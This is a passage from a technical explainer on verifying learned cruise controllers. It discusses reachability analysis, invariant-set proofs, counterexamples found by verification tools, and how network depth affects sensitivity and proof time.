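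Readability did make it possible to check the automaton without the brake state, and SpaceEx found a possible collision. SpaceEx computes a set of reachable states somewhat larger than the true one, so a collision in that set may be impossible in reality. For the single-mode rule the danger is real, because the 15-second collision calculated above takes place entirely within the motorway limits.

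Lin and colleagues give another argument for the brake state, which is that the single-mode rule cannot brake hard enough. They calculate its strongest deceleration as 1.68 m/s², with the follower at 33 m/s and the lead car stationary. Their printed parameters give 1.53 m/s², even at zero gap:

−0.0425 × 33 − 0.0051 × (22.37 + 0.1 × 33) = −1.53

The published figure fits if the last parameter, the extra desired gap per m/s of speed, is 1.0 rather than 0.1, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint. A closing speed of 33 m/s is impossible in either setting. On the motorway, the closing speed cannot exceed 11 m/s, and the rule brakes there at no more than about 0.6 m/s², or 0.75 m/s² with the other parameter value. These corrections strengthen the argument that the rule brakes too weakly. With the parameter at 1.0, the follower in the earlier example still hits the lead car at about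 6 m/s.

### A readable driver model that crashed

Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, tried a different kind of readable model. Active inference is a theory of human cognition in which people keep an internal model of the world and act to reach the states they prefer while reducing their uncertainty. The model receives the gap, the relative speed and the rate at which the lead car's image grows in the driver's view. From these it calculates a belief, which is a probability for each of 20 possible traffic states. It then favours actions with a low expected cost over the steps ahead:

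cost = expected mismatch between the next belief and the preferred states + expected uncertainty about the next observation

An engineer can plot both the beliefs and the preferences, and so predict much of the model's behaviour without running it. The preferences are strongest for a gap of 18 m and no speed difference, which is consistent with the drivers the model learned from. The model's readability comes from what its parts represent and has little to do with size. It has 7,670 parameters, more than either of the neural networks Wei and colleagues compared it with (4,125 and 6,465).

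Wei and colleagues trained every model 15 times from different random starting points, using drone recordings of a Chinese highway. They simulated the models behind recorded lead cars, some from the lanes used for training and some from the opposite lanes, where traffic was faster and less dense. No model crashed in the opposite lanes. The active-inference model and both networks crashed in the training lanes, but the IDM never did. The active-inference model crashed substantially more often than the plain feed-forward network, and its collision rate varied greatly between training runs. The plain network also followed the human trajectories most closely.

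The model's structure did help explain one of its rear-end collisions. At first, its belief correctly reflected that the lead car was getting closer, and the model braked. From about three seconds before the crash, the lead car's image grew faster and faster, but the model's belief stopped changing and its choice of braking became less certain. The recordings contained no crashes, and none of the model's 20 learned states represented a situation this urgent.

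Based on this diagnosis, Wei and colleagues replaced the learned prediction of traffic with a simple physics model that assumes the lead car keeps its speed. They kept the learned preferences and had a planner search for the best sequence of actions over the next 0.6 seconds. The repaired model avoided all the crashes in the same scenarios, but many more of its trajectories departed widely from the human ones.

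The repair supports the diagnosis but does not fully confirm it, because it changed both the prediction and the way the model chooses actions. The repaired model avoided the crashes that prompted the repair, but that is weak evidence about how it would behave in other scenarios. Wei and colleagues believe that existing interpretability tools could not analyse the neural networks in this way. They may be right about tracing a fault to an internal belief, but the imitation follower's behaviour in the adversarial tests was enough to reach an equally practical diagnosis, that it ignored closing speed above a two-second headway.

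### What readability adds to a safety case

Knowing how a controller works helps engineers decide what to test. Once they know that the active-inference model has no state for a near-crash, they can test urgent situations first instead of waiting for one to appear in a random sample. A readable controller also helps with type approval under Regulation 171, because an authority could compare the automaton's modes with the car's behaviour on the track.

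Looking inside the network helps less with reusing old safety evidence after a change. Wei and colleagues could replace one part of their model without changing its preferences, but the repaired model drove differently even where the original had not crashed. Developers would therefore have to rerun the earlier simulations, as they would for a retrained network.

A readable controller can still be hard to analyse. A few lines of algebra revealed the linear follower's collision, but analysing the automaton required a model checker, and Wei and colleagues assessed the active-inference model only by simulation. A small ReLU network, by contrast, is unreadable but consists entirely of linear pieces, so a computer can analyse it mathematically even if nobody knows what any neuron represents.

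## What can formal verification prove about a learned cruise controller?

Formal verification uses this kind of mathematical analysis to prove that a stated property holds for every input, or every possible trip, in a stated range. If the property fails, the tool can often supply a counterexample, a specific state in which it fails. By the 3/n bound, a thousand test runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%. A proof rules out any violation of the property within the stated range, so its value depends on which property and range it covers.

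Some proofs about cruise controllers cover single outputs, others cover every state the car can reach within a few seconds, and the broadest cover trips of any length.

### Single outputs

The earlier requirement was that, at speeds up to 30 m/s, the controller shall not accelerate while the time headway is below 2.25 seconds. To check a network against it, a tool searches that speed range for a state in which s < 2.25·v and a > 0. Within each linear region of the network, the tool can find the highest acceleration at these short headways by linear programming, a standard kind of optimisation that computers do quickly. If that maximum is zero or less in every region, the network always meets the requirement.

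This removes the weakness of plotting, which can miss faults between the plotted points. In the earlier example, a plot in 1 m steps missed a fault that three neurons caused near a gap of 67.5 m. If the rest of the network outputs zero there, a verification tool would return a state such as 30 m/s with a gap of 67.4 m, where the network outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s².

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), a report on a contest between such tools, calls this open-loop verification. The method, which Demarchi and colleagues used on their cruise-control networks, does not cover where the car goes next. A network that outputs zero whenever the headway is below 2.25 seconds meets the requirement, but if its car is travelling at 30 m/s, 60 m behind another travelling at 20 m/s, the two collide six seconds later.

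### Every state within a few seconds

Reachability analysis, which SpaceEx performed on the automaton, accounts for the car's motion. For a network, a tool typically starts with a set of possible states, calculates the states the car could be in after one step, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps.

The 2026 tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains that computing the exact sets is generally intractable when the motion is nonlinear and controlled by a neural network. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, as SpaceEx does. This is a larger set guaranteed to contain the true one, so it may include collisions that can't actually happen.

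A small example shows how this can fail for a safe controller. Suppose a follower is 10 to 20 m behind a lead car that holds its speed. To keep the arithmetic short, the follower's controller sets speed directly. Once a second, it picks a closing speed, in m/s, equal to 0.6 times the gap in metres. From 20 m, the follower closes at 12 m/s and is 8 m behind a second later. From 10 m, it closes at 6 m/s and is 4 m behind a second later. Each second leaves 40% of the previous gap, so the follower never hits the lead car.

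Now suppose the tool stores only a range for each quantity: 10 to 20 m for the gap and 6 to 12 m/s for the closing speed. After one second, it calculates

smallest gap = 10 − 12 = −2 m

largest gap = 20 − 6 = 14 m

The negative gap would mean a collision, but it appears only because the tool combined the shortest gap with the closing speed for the longest gap. Although the controller is safe, the tool can only return "unknown".

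The tool can prove the first second safe if it splits the starting set in two. It then calculates that starting gaps of 10 to 15 m lead to gaps of 1 to 9 m, and that starting gaps of 15 to 20 m lead to gaps of 3 to 11 m. But if it merges these results, it starts the next second with a range of 1 to 11 m instead of the true 4 to 8 m, and it must split that range into at least five pieces to prove the next second safe. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of an automatic drug-dosing system, argues that such compounding errors limit these tools to finite periods.

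### Trips of any length

An unlimited-time proof uses an invariant set, a set of states that the controlled car never leaves once it has started inside. If the lead car holds its speed and the follower can brake at up to B, a natural choice is every state in which the follower still has room to slow to the lead car's speed. While the car is closing in, that means

s > Δv² / (2B)

With B = 4 m/s² and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap must exceed 12.5 m.

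The proof works by induction. The car starts inside the set. If every command the network can give inside the set keeps the car there until the next decision, the car stays inside for ever, and no state in the set is a collision. For a car that is still closing in after a time T between decisions, the condition on the command a is

s − Δv·T − a·T²/2 > (Δv + a·T)² / (2B)

Suppose T is 0.1 seconds and the closing speed is 10 m/s. At a gap of 14 m, the network may hold the car's speed, because the gap at the next decision will be 13 m. At 13 m, holding speed would leave only 12 m, so the network has to brake at about 2 m/s² or more.

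*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that turns the question of whether a controller is safe over an endless trip into a question about its individual outputs, which a tool can answer without simulating motion. An engineer first proves a general rule for safe driving in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine program steps with continuous motion. The rule allows many possible commands. VerSAILLE then derives the condition a network must meet for the proof to cover it too.

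The condition contains squared terms, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues wrote another tool, N3V. It encloses each curve between straight lines, passes the linear problem to an existing verifier, and checks each apparent counterexample region against the exact formula. The network is a single linear formula within each region, which keeps the exact check manageable. For one cruise-control network, N3V discarded between 1,306 and 5,658 false counterexample regions, depending on how closely the lines followed the curves.

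### Five seconds behind a braking car

Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, presented a reachability tool and tried it on a learned cruise controller with five layers of 20 ReLU neurons. The follower travels at 30 to 30.5 m/s, 59 to 62 m behind the lead car, when the lead car starts to brake at 5 m/s². The property is a distance rule. For the next five seconds, the gap in metres must be at least

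10 + 1.4 × own speed

At 30 m/s this is 52 m. Tran and colleagues ran the analysis for six 1 m/s ranges of the lead car's initial speed, from 24 to 30 m/s.

NNV describes the possible states with star sets, which preserve the link between the car's state and the controller's command. With this link, the new gap in the example above would be s − 0.6·s = 0.4·s, or exactly 4 to 8 m. The exact version of the method splits a set in two wherever a neuron could be either on or off, so the number of sets grows quickly over time. The approximate version, which Tran and colleagues used for the main results, encloses the possibilities in one larger set.

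With a linear model of the vehicles, NNV proved the distance rule for all three speed ranges from 27 to 30 m/s, in under ten seconds each. In the three ranges from 24 to 27 m/s, the controller broke the rule. These failures are real within the model rather than products of over-approximation, because NNV reports a system as unsafe only after finding a concrete counterexample in simulation.

A follower can break the rule without hitting the lead car, since a gap of 51 m at 30 m/s already counts as a violation. The violations were still avoidable, because a follower that immediately braked as hard as the lead car would have kept to the rule even from the least favourable starting state.

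Tran and colleagues then added a small friction term to the vehicle model, which made it nonlinear. The same network broke the rule in all six ranges. They call this surprising and attribute it to training the network on the linear model. The friction slows a car at 30 m/s by only about 0.045 m/s², which shifts its position by about half a metre over five seconds. The proofs for the linear model may therefore have had very little margin. However, the nonlinear model also uses continuous time rather than 0.1-second steps, so friction may not explain the whole difference.

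The five-second limit also means that safety is not proved for the most dangerous part of an emergency stop. Both models include a lag between command and acceleration, so a lead car that starts at 30 m/s is still travelling at about 7.5 m/s when the analysis ends.

This scenario is still used as a benchmark. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a branch-and-bound method on problems that include a cruise controller with the same five layers of 20 neurons and a lead car that brakes abruptly. The method splits a problem into smaller cases when its bounds are too loose.

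### Four controllers checked in code

A proof about a network's formula does not cover the program that loads and runs it. In 2024, researchers checked the actual code of four cruise controllers, three classical and one learned. In their vehicle model, the follower makes a decision every 0.2 seconds, and both cars can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 4 m/s². The follower must keep a gap of at least 5 m and a headway of at least one second.

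The researchers first computed a controlled invariant set, a set of states from which suitable commands can keep the car within these limits. They then checked whether any command took the car out of the set, using a bounded model checker, which searches a program's possible executions for one that breaks a condition. They repeated this for several sets. A setting called the look-ahead determined the size of the set, and a larger set gave a controller more chances to fail.

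The results do not favour classical controllers as a group:

| Controller | Result |
|---|---|
| Model predictive controller | Verified on every set |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Verified on the smallest set, counterexamples on all larger ones |
| Proportional controller | Counterexamples found |
| Network with one hidden layer of 30 neurons | Counterexamples on every set |

The predictive controller had an advantage because its designers had built the same vehicle model and limits into it. It was also the hardest classical controller to read, with more than 5,500 lines of code and 348 feedback formulas, so its success came from its design and had little to do with simplicity.

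The proportional controller's fault is that, like the optimal-velocity model, it ignores the lead car's speed. It compares the car's own speed with the gap divided by 1.8 seconds and brakes at three times the difference. Suppose a follower at 30 m/s is 53 m behind a lead car that is braking at 4 m/s² from 25 m/s. The follower needs to brake at about 3.4 m/s² to avoid a collision, but the controller commands only 1.7 m/s².

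In their counterexamples, the IDM and the network were already braking at nearly 4 m/s². The states were inside the safe set, but the headway was short and the lead car was braking at its limit. From there, braking slightly less than the limit allowed was enough to take the follower out of the set. The formula printed for the IDM adds the current gap to the desired gap and divides the sum by a recommended distance, whereas the standard IDM divides the desired gap by the current one. If the tested code used the printed formula, the verdict does not apply to the standard IDM.

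The network was trained with DDPG, the same algorithm used for FollowNet's collision-free controller. The two results are compatible because FollowNet's lead cars replayed ordinary traffic, while the model checker allowed the lead car any braking within the limits.

The model checker could not analyse the network directly within its one-hour limit on any set. The researchers therefore checked the surrounding code with a stand-in network of three neurons, which took about ten minutes, and checked the real network separately with a dedicated verifier called Marabou, which took about one minute. This leaves a small possibility of undetected errors, because nobody ran the model checker on the code and the full network together for every possible state.

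### Finding unsafe states and retraining on them

Teuber and colleagues applied N3V to two cruise-control networks they had trained by reinforcement learning. One had two layers of 64 neurons and the other had four. The analysis covered every state in the invariant set with a gap of up to 100 m and a relative speed of up to 200 m/s in either direction.

About 3% of the four-layer network's inputs led to unsafe commands. Simulations started from these inputs produced crashes, including one that followed a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 m and a closing speed of about 25 m/s. The 3% is a share of possible inputs, not a crash rate, because a car in traffic encounters some states far more often than others. Teuber and colleagues do not report this share for the two-layer network, so their results cannot show whether the extra layers made the controller less safe.

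They then trained the four-layer network further, starting about 13% of the simulated trips inside the regions where N3V had found counterexamples. After two rounds of this, N3V proved the network safe for trips of any length, except at gaps below 8 cm with almost no relative speed. A backup braking controller could cover those states.

This is a better repair than the adversarial training described earlier, which still left the follower crashing in about 3% of drives with new adversaries. N3V lists every region that contains a failure, so the developer knows when none are left, whereas an adversary finds only some of the failures. Verifying the retrained network took about two minutes. The analysis of the car's motion does not depend on the weights, so the developer can reuse it and repeat only the network check. Retraining still invalidates the old proof, but replacing it takes much less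 time than repeating a test programme.

Reachability tools did poorly on the same problem. Teuber and colleagues tested four of them on 0.009% of the states. Three were inconclusive, and NNV needed 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second. NNV also could not represent the curved boundary of the invariant set. When Teuber and colleagues used a slightly smaller set with straight edges instead, NNV "verified" part of the original network, although that network had known counterexamples. The smaller set left out the states near the boundary, where unsafe commands are most likely. An over-approximation can fail to prove a safe controller safe, but leaving out states is worse because it can produce a false proof.

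*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) obtains results that hold for unlimited time by computing reachable states. It allows up to 200 steps, and in every cruise-control run the calculation reached a fixed point, where another step adds no new states. The car can then never leave the computed set, called an invariant set. Compounding errors therefore do not always limit reachability analysis to short periods.

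Both unlimited-time results assume that the lead car never changes speed. Under that assumption, a car travelling at 30 m/s 1 m behind another car at the same speed is safe, because it is not closing in. If the lead car could make an emergency stop, the follower would need at least the 37.5 m calculated earlier.

The 2024 proof also uses numbers far from those of a real car. Teuber and colleagues set the maximum braking to 100, which is about ten times the acceleration of gravity if the units are metres and seconds. With such brakes, a car closing at 25 m/s needs about 3 m to match the lead car's speed, compared with 39 m at a braking limit of 8 m/s². The method works for any values, but this proof covers only a car with unrealistically strong brakes.

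### A thousand clean runs, then thousands of counterexamples

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, modeled a more realistic lead car, which may brake or accelerate at any moment, within fixed limits. The follower reacts within a maximum time T and can always brake at a guaranteed minimum rate. Its network chooses whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate.

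A state is in the invariant set if the follower, braking at its guaranteed minimum, would stop before reaching a lead car that brakes as hard as possible. The arithmetic is the same as for the smallest safe gap of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Inside the set, the network may always brake. It may hold its speed only if the gap exceeds that smallest safe gap, with T as the response time, and it needs a still longer gap to accelerate. Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that any controller that follows these rules avoids a collision on a trip of any length. Whether a network follows the rules still had to be checked.

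The first network, which had two layers of 256 neurons, completed 1,000 trips without a crash in highway-env, an open-source traffic simulator. Verification then took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 counterexample regions. Simulations that started in these regions produced 538 crashes behind ordinary simulated drivers, all of which the follower could have avoided by braking. In a separate test, where the lead car made emergency stops and the follower was limited to its minimum braking, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 trips.

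This is partly because the simulator's other cars follow the IDM and rarely brake hard, so the network had almost no chance to learn about emergency stops. Prebet and colleagues changed the training so that another car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop at each decision, and 80% of trips started inside the invariant set. They also cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons, because the computation needed for verification can grow exponentially with network size.

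The new network had no crashes in 1,000 trips with emergency stops. Verification, now with up to five cars on the road, still found 11,059 counterexample regions. Prebet and colleagues simulated trips from a representative state in each region:

| Lead car | Crashes with the network in control | Of these, also a crash under full braking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulated driver | 4,852 | 181 |
| Emergency stop | 8,713 | 40 |

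The 181 and 40 cases seemed to contradict the proof, which guarantees that full braking avoids a collision from any state in the invariant set. Prebet and colleagues traced them to the simulator, which moves the cars in short time steps and treats speed as constant within each one, like the two-line update given earlier. For example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s travels exactly 10 m before it stops. With ten steps per second, the update gives 10.5 m, so a car that starts 10.2 m from a stationary obstacle hits it in the simulation but would stop in time on a real road. With a hundred steps per second, the update gives 10.05 m and the collision disappears.

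These cases are therefore errors in the simulation of full braking. The errors do not explain the network's crashes, because it still crashed in almost all of these cases when Prebet and colleagues used finer steps. Even in the coarse simulation, full braking would have prevented more than 95% of the crashes behind ordinary drivers and more than 99% of those behind a stopping car.

Prebet and colleagues suspect that the simulator starts its trips from a small part of the permitted states, which would explain how the network can have a clean test record despite thousands of counterexamples. The count of 11,059 regions doesn't measure how dangerous the network is, because a region can be large or tiny. Comparing it with the first network's 14,917 would also be misleading, because the two analyses covered different numbers of cars.

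The simulator's "slower" command also differed from its written specification. In the original setup, it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s and left the acceleration to a second controller, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond by speeding up to 15 m/s. A proof that assumes the command always brakes could not apply to that car. Prebet and colleagues had to change the simulator's settings and train new networks before they could verify anything, and they conclude that highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers.

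### From the model to the road

Each of these proofs concerns a mathematical model of two or more cars. The models differ in what they allow:

| Controllers | Lead car | Follower's response | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers of 20 neurons | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Decision every 0.1 s, then a lag | 5 seconds |
| Four controllers checked in code | Accelerates at up to 2 m/s², brakes at up to 4 m/s² | Decision every 0.2 s, no lag | Unlimited |
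| Two and four layers of 64 neurons | Holds its speed | Decision every 0.1 s, no lag | Unlimited |
| Highway networks | Any acceleration within fixed limits | Decision within a maximum time, no lag | Unlimited |

These proofs all assume that the controller knows the gap and both speeds exactly. None covers a failed radar, a lead car that the camera does not recognise or a road too slippery for the assumed braking. The verification software can also contain errors. Rounding in computer arithmetic has occasionally made some network verifiers return wrong results.

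Engineers can make a model more realistic by replacing exact values with ranges, as Prebet and colleagues did for reaction time and braking, but the required gap then grows. In the earlier example, a car closing at 10 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needed 12.5 m. If the brakes take half a second to respond, it needs 17.5 m. If the radar may also read the gap 1 m too long and the closing speed 0.5 m/s too low, it needs about 20 m. If the road may also be wet enough to limit braking to 3 m/s², it needs almost 25 m, twice the original distance. The network has to keep the longer gap even when the sensors are accurate and the road is dry, because the proof covers the worst combination.

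Other drivers can also put the car in a state that the proof does not cover. In Regulation 171's cut-in test, a car moves in 20.8 m ahead with a closing speed of 13.9 m/s. Even if that car then holds its speed, a follower whose proof relies on braking at 4 m/s² needs 24.2 m to avoid a collision. The cut-in therefore puts the follower outside the invariant set, even though the network made no mistake. Braking harder than the proof assumed could still prevent a collision, but the proof does not guarantee that the network will brake that hard.

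## How could adding layers change a controller's behaviour?

Li and colleagues repeat the claim that adding layers may make the driving itself less safe. Extra layers could do that by making the acceleration react more sharply to small changes in the inputs, by breaking it into more linear pieces, or by letting the network fit more noise. They could also make a proof take longer without changing the driving. Prebet and colleagues made their highway network smaller to shorten the verification.

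### Sharper reactions

The Lipschitz constant of a controller is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its inputs. For a ReLU network, it equals the steepest slope of any linear piece. A high value can be dangerous because it turns radar noise into jerky acceleration, and because strong, delayed reactions can make a car overshoot.

Each layer has a norm, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a change in what it receives. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so the stretching can only come from the weights, and the factors multiply:

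Lipschitz constant ≤ norm of layer 1 × norm of layer 2 × … × norm of the last layer

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) formally bounds how much a network's output can change per unit change in its input by multiplying the norms of its layers. If every layer, including the output layer, has a norm of 1.5, the bound is 1.5² = 2.25 for two layers and 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, for five. If a gap reading jumps by 0.5 m, the acceleration can jump by at most 1.1 m/s² in the two-layer network and 3.8 m/s² in the five-layer network.

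These are upper limits, and a network reaches them only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer multiplies changes in the gap by 1.5 and changes in the closing speed by 0.5, and the next does the reverse. The product of the norms is 2.25, but the two layers together multiply every change by 0.75. The bound grows with depth only if the norms exceed 1. If each norm is 0.8, the bound falls from 0.64 for two layers to 0.33 for five. A designer can keep the bound at 1 for any depth by holding every norm to 1.

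Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for large networks. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) therefore compared the product of norms, which is an upper bound, with a lower bound, the steepest slope found at the training examples. For a small classifier with two inputs, the lower bound was 136 and the product 389. Sampling a million points raised the lower bound to 144. For ResNet50, an image network with 50 layers, the product exceeded the lower bound by about 40 orders of magnitude, which made it practically useless as an estimate for that network.

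Networks with random weights are easier to analyse. In *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019), the bounds grow exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width, and they fall when the same number of neurons is arranged in fewer, wider layers. But that study drew its weights with a variance of 1, at which a layer of 20 ReLU neurons typically multiplies the length of a signal by √(20/2), or about 3.2. Common initialisation schemes prevent this growth by using smaller weights in wider layers. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) proves upper and lower bounds, and the gap between them widens exponentially with depth. So even for random weights, theory gives a much less precise estimate of a deep network's sensitivity than of a shallow one's.

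Training then changes the weights, and in one of Khromov and Singh's networks, with hidden layers of 256 neurons, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training. They also found that in small trained classifiers both bounds rose with each layer after the second. This is the best evidence here that depth increases sensitivity in practice, because the lower bound is a slope the network actually has. However, these classifiers were trained without any limit on their slopes. A classifier also has to switch abruptly between classes, while a cruise controller mostly learns accelerations that vary gradually.

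Low sensitivity doesn't make a controller safe either. The linear rule fitted to human driving has a Lipschitz constant of only about 0.04, yet it hit a slower car after 15 seconds. The follower with gains of 0.6 and 0.1, which was just string stable, has a constant of about 0.6. Capping the constant at 0.3 would therefore exclude the better controller and allow the one that crashed.

### More linear pieces

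Depth can multiply the number of linear pieces because each layer can fold the output of the one before. Take a network whose only input is the gap, scaled so that 0 to 100 m becomes x from 0 to 1. Two neurons can compute

2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5)

which rises from 0 to 1 at 50 m and falls back to 0 at 100 m. That makes two pieces. If a second layer applies the same formula to the result, the output rises and falls twice, in four pieces. Five such layers make 32 pieces from ten neurons, while a single layer of ten neurons can make at most 11. If the network used this output as an acceleration in m/s², the command would swing between 0 and 1 about every 3 m.

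For more inputs, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a formula for a number of regions that a network of a given shape can reach with suitable weights. For Wu and Work's deep network, with three inputs and three hidden layers of 32, it gives

10 × 10 × 5,489 = 548,900

Here 5,489 is the most that one layer of 32 neurons can make, and each 10 is 32/3 rounded down. The maximum for their wide network, calculated earlier, is 147,537.

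Such counts require carefully chosen weights. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), a deep network can also have just one region. Before training, the average number of regions along a straight line through the inputs grows in proportion to the total number of neurons, however many layers they form. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports that the count typically stays far below its maximum throughout training, even on tasks where more regions would help. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) reports that a layer with few active neurons limits what later layers can divide, and that a shallow network with many inputs may define more regions than a deeper one.

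Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) made the most relevant measurements for a cruise controller in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning to train small control networks to move four simulated robots. They tried 18 network shapes, with 32 to 192 neurons in one to four hidden layers, and trained each from five random starts. They counted how often the robot's path crossed from one linear region into another.

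The number of crossings per unit of distance depended mainly on the number of neurons, and was slightly higher in deeper networks. Adding a layer of 20 neurons to a controller should therefore create about as many pieces as adding 20 neurons to its existing layers, or at most slightly more. On a two-legged running robot, training raised the number of crossings along a fixed path by about 50%, far less than exponential growth would allow. Cohan and colleagues studied robots, not cars, but their networks are similar in size and type to those in car-following research.

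Having more pieces doesn't necessarily make a controller more dangerous, since one with thousands can approximate a smooth, cautious rule and one with only two can brake far too late. The number of pieces matters mostly for testing, because the more there are, the smaller the range of nearby inputs each passed test covers.

### More noise in the fit

According to textbook statistics, as a model gains parameters, its error on new data first falls and then rises because of overfitting. As neural networks grow, however, their test error often peaks at about the size where they can just fit every training example, then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. A common explanation is that a network at the peak can fit all the noisy examples in very few ways, while a larger one can fit them in many ways and training tends to find a smoother fit.

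Khromov and Singh found the same pattern in sensitivity. As they widened their networks, both Lipschitz bounds rose to a peak and then fell. A bigger network can therefore be smoother than a smaller one, which is evidence against the idea that larger networks are always more erratic.

This finding offers little reassurance about cruise control. Khromov and Singh varied width rather than depth in that experiment, and their networks classified images and similar data. The second fall also occurs only when a network is large enough to fit every training example, and car-following networks are usually far too small. Wu and Work's deep network has 2,273 parameters, while HighD's roughly 8,800 training events, each 15 seconds long with ten readings a second, contain about 1.3 million readings.

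With so much data, extra parameters may cause little overfitting. In linear regression with p parameters and n independent examples, fitting noise raises the expected test error by roughly p/n of the noise variance. If all 1.3 million readings were independent, that would be 0.17% for 2,273 parameters and 0.04% for the wide network's 481. But successive readings are nearly identical, and if each event counted as a single example, the figures would be 26% and 5.5%. The true figures probably lie somewhere between, and a neural network isn't a linear regression, so these numbers are only a guide to when overfitting might matter. The risk is serious with a few hundred events and much smaller with tens of thousands.

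A network trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed list of noisy answers to memorise, so neither the textbook curve nor double descent applies in the same form. It can still specialise in the situations its simulator provides, as the follower trained against a single adversary did.

### Longer proofs

There is better evidence that larger networks take more computation to verify. The neuron described earlier computes max(0, 1.5·v − s), which is max(0, 45 − s) for a car at 30 m/s. It is always off for gaps from 50 to 60 m and always on for gaps from 30 to 40 m, so a verification tool checking either range can replace it with an exact linear formula. Between 40 and 50 m, 45 − s runs from 5 to −5, so the neuron is on for some gaps and off for others.

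The tool can split the range at 45 m and treat each half exactly. In the worst case, n undecided neurons require 2ⁿ cases, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about a million for twenty. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) point out in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* that usually only a small share of the neurons is undecided for a given input range. Their tool, Neurify, splits only those.

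Alternatively, the tool can relax the neuron, enclosing its bent response between straight lines. If the sum ranges from l to u, the largest error is

−l·u / (u − l)

Here that is 25/10 = 2.5. At a gap of 45 m the neuron's true output is 0, but the tool has to allow for any value up to 2.5.

Depth has its own effect because relaxation error can grow as it passes through the layers. In the first hidden layer, every sum is an exact linear formula of the inputs, so the tool can determine exactly which neurons are undecided. Later layers receive the relaxation error from earlier ones. If four more layers follow, and each can multiply a difference by up to 1.5, an error of 2.5 can grow to almost 13, and each of those layers may add errors of its own. The wider ranges can also leave more neurons undecided, which requires more splitting.

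Wider layers also make networks harder to verify. Wang and colleagues checked 500 properties on each of three digit-recognition networks, all with two hidden layers. With 24 neurons per layer, Neurify settled every property within its one-hour limit. With 50 neurons per layer, it ran out of time on 35 properties, and with 512, on 137. On a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six layers of 50 neurons, it settled all 178 properties. The number of layers alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a proof will finish. The result doesn't show that depth is harmless, because the collision-avoidance networks have five inputs instead of 784, which makes them much easier to analyse.

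The model of the car can affect analysis time as much as the network does. In *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022), the same cruise-control network took 0.86, 14.9 or 998.7 seconds to analyse, depending on which of three vehicle models the tool used. *OVERT* (2021) tested a different method, so its results aren't directly comparable. On problems that included cruise control, it found that its solver was more sensitive to the yes-or-no choices that came from the network than to those from the motion. Analysis time also depends on the tool. On the aircraft networks, Neurify was on average about 20 times as fast as its predecessor.

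### Replacing five layers with two

Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, tried to make verification easier by proving properties of a smaller network. They took a cruise controller with five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons and replaced it with one that had two hidden layers of five, which cut the parameters from 1,821 to 66. Both controllers have five inputs: the set speed, the desired time headway, the car's speed, the gap and the relative speed.

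To compare the small network with the large one, they built a combined network that runs both on the same inputs. They padded the shorter network with layers that leave its output unchanged, so that both have the same number of layers, and added a final layer that subtracts one output from the other. A reachability tool then computed an upper bound of 1.0234 on the size of this difference over the whole input range. The large network's accelerations must lie within the small network's range widened by that bound, so the rest of the analysis can use the small network.

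Xiang and Shao based the network part of the analysis on an interval method from *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020). Analysing three seconds of driving took 12.355 seconds with the original controller and 1.099 seconds with the replacement, about one-eleventh as long. They don't report how long the 1.0234 took to compute. They say the calculation is normally done once, but a developer would have to repeat it whenever retraining changed the large network.

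Whether a difference of 1.0234 is small depends on the controller's range of acceleration, which the paper doesn't give. If the output is in m/s² and ranges from −4 to 2, as it does for the four controllers checked in code, the difference is 17% of the range. It is also about half of the 2 m/s² at which the lead car brakes in the paper's scenario, and can turn gentle braking into gentle acceleration.

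With the half-second lag in their vehicle model, an extra 1.0234 m/s² of acceleration for three seconds brings the car about 3.3 m closer to the one ahead and makes it 2.6 m/s faster. Their safety rule, like that of Tran and colleagues, requires a gap of at least 10 m plus 1.4 seconds of travel, so the extra speed raises the required gap by another 3.6 m. The extra acceleration can therefore reduce the safety margin by 6.9 m.

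Xiang and Shao could tolerate that difference because their scenario is easy. Both cars start at about 30 m/s with a gap of at least 83 m, about 31 m more than the rule requires. Even a follower that accelerated at 2 m/s² for the whole three seconds would keep to the rule. In Tran and colleagues' harder scenario, the starting margin can be as little as 6.3 m, and the same difference would use it all up.

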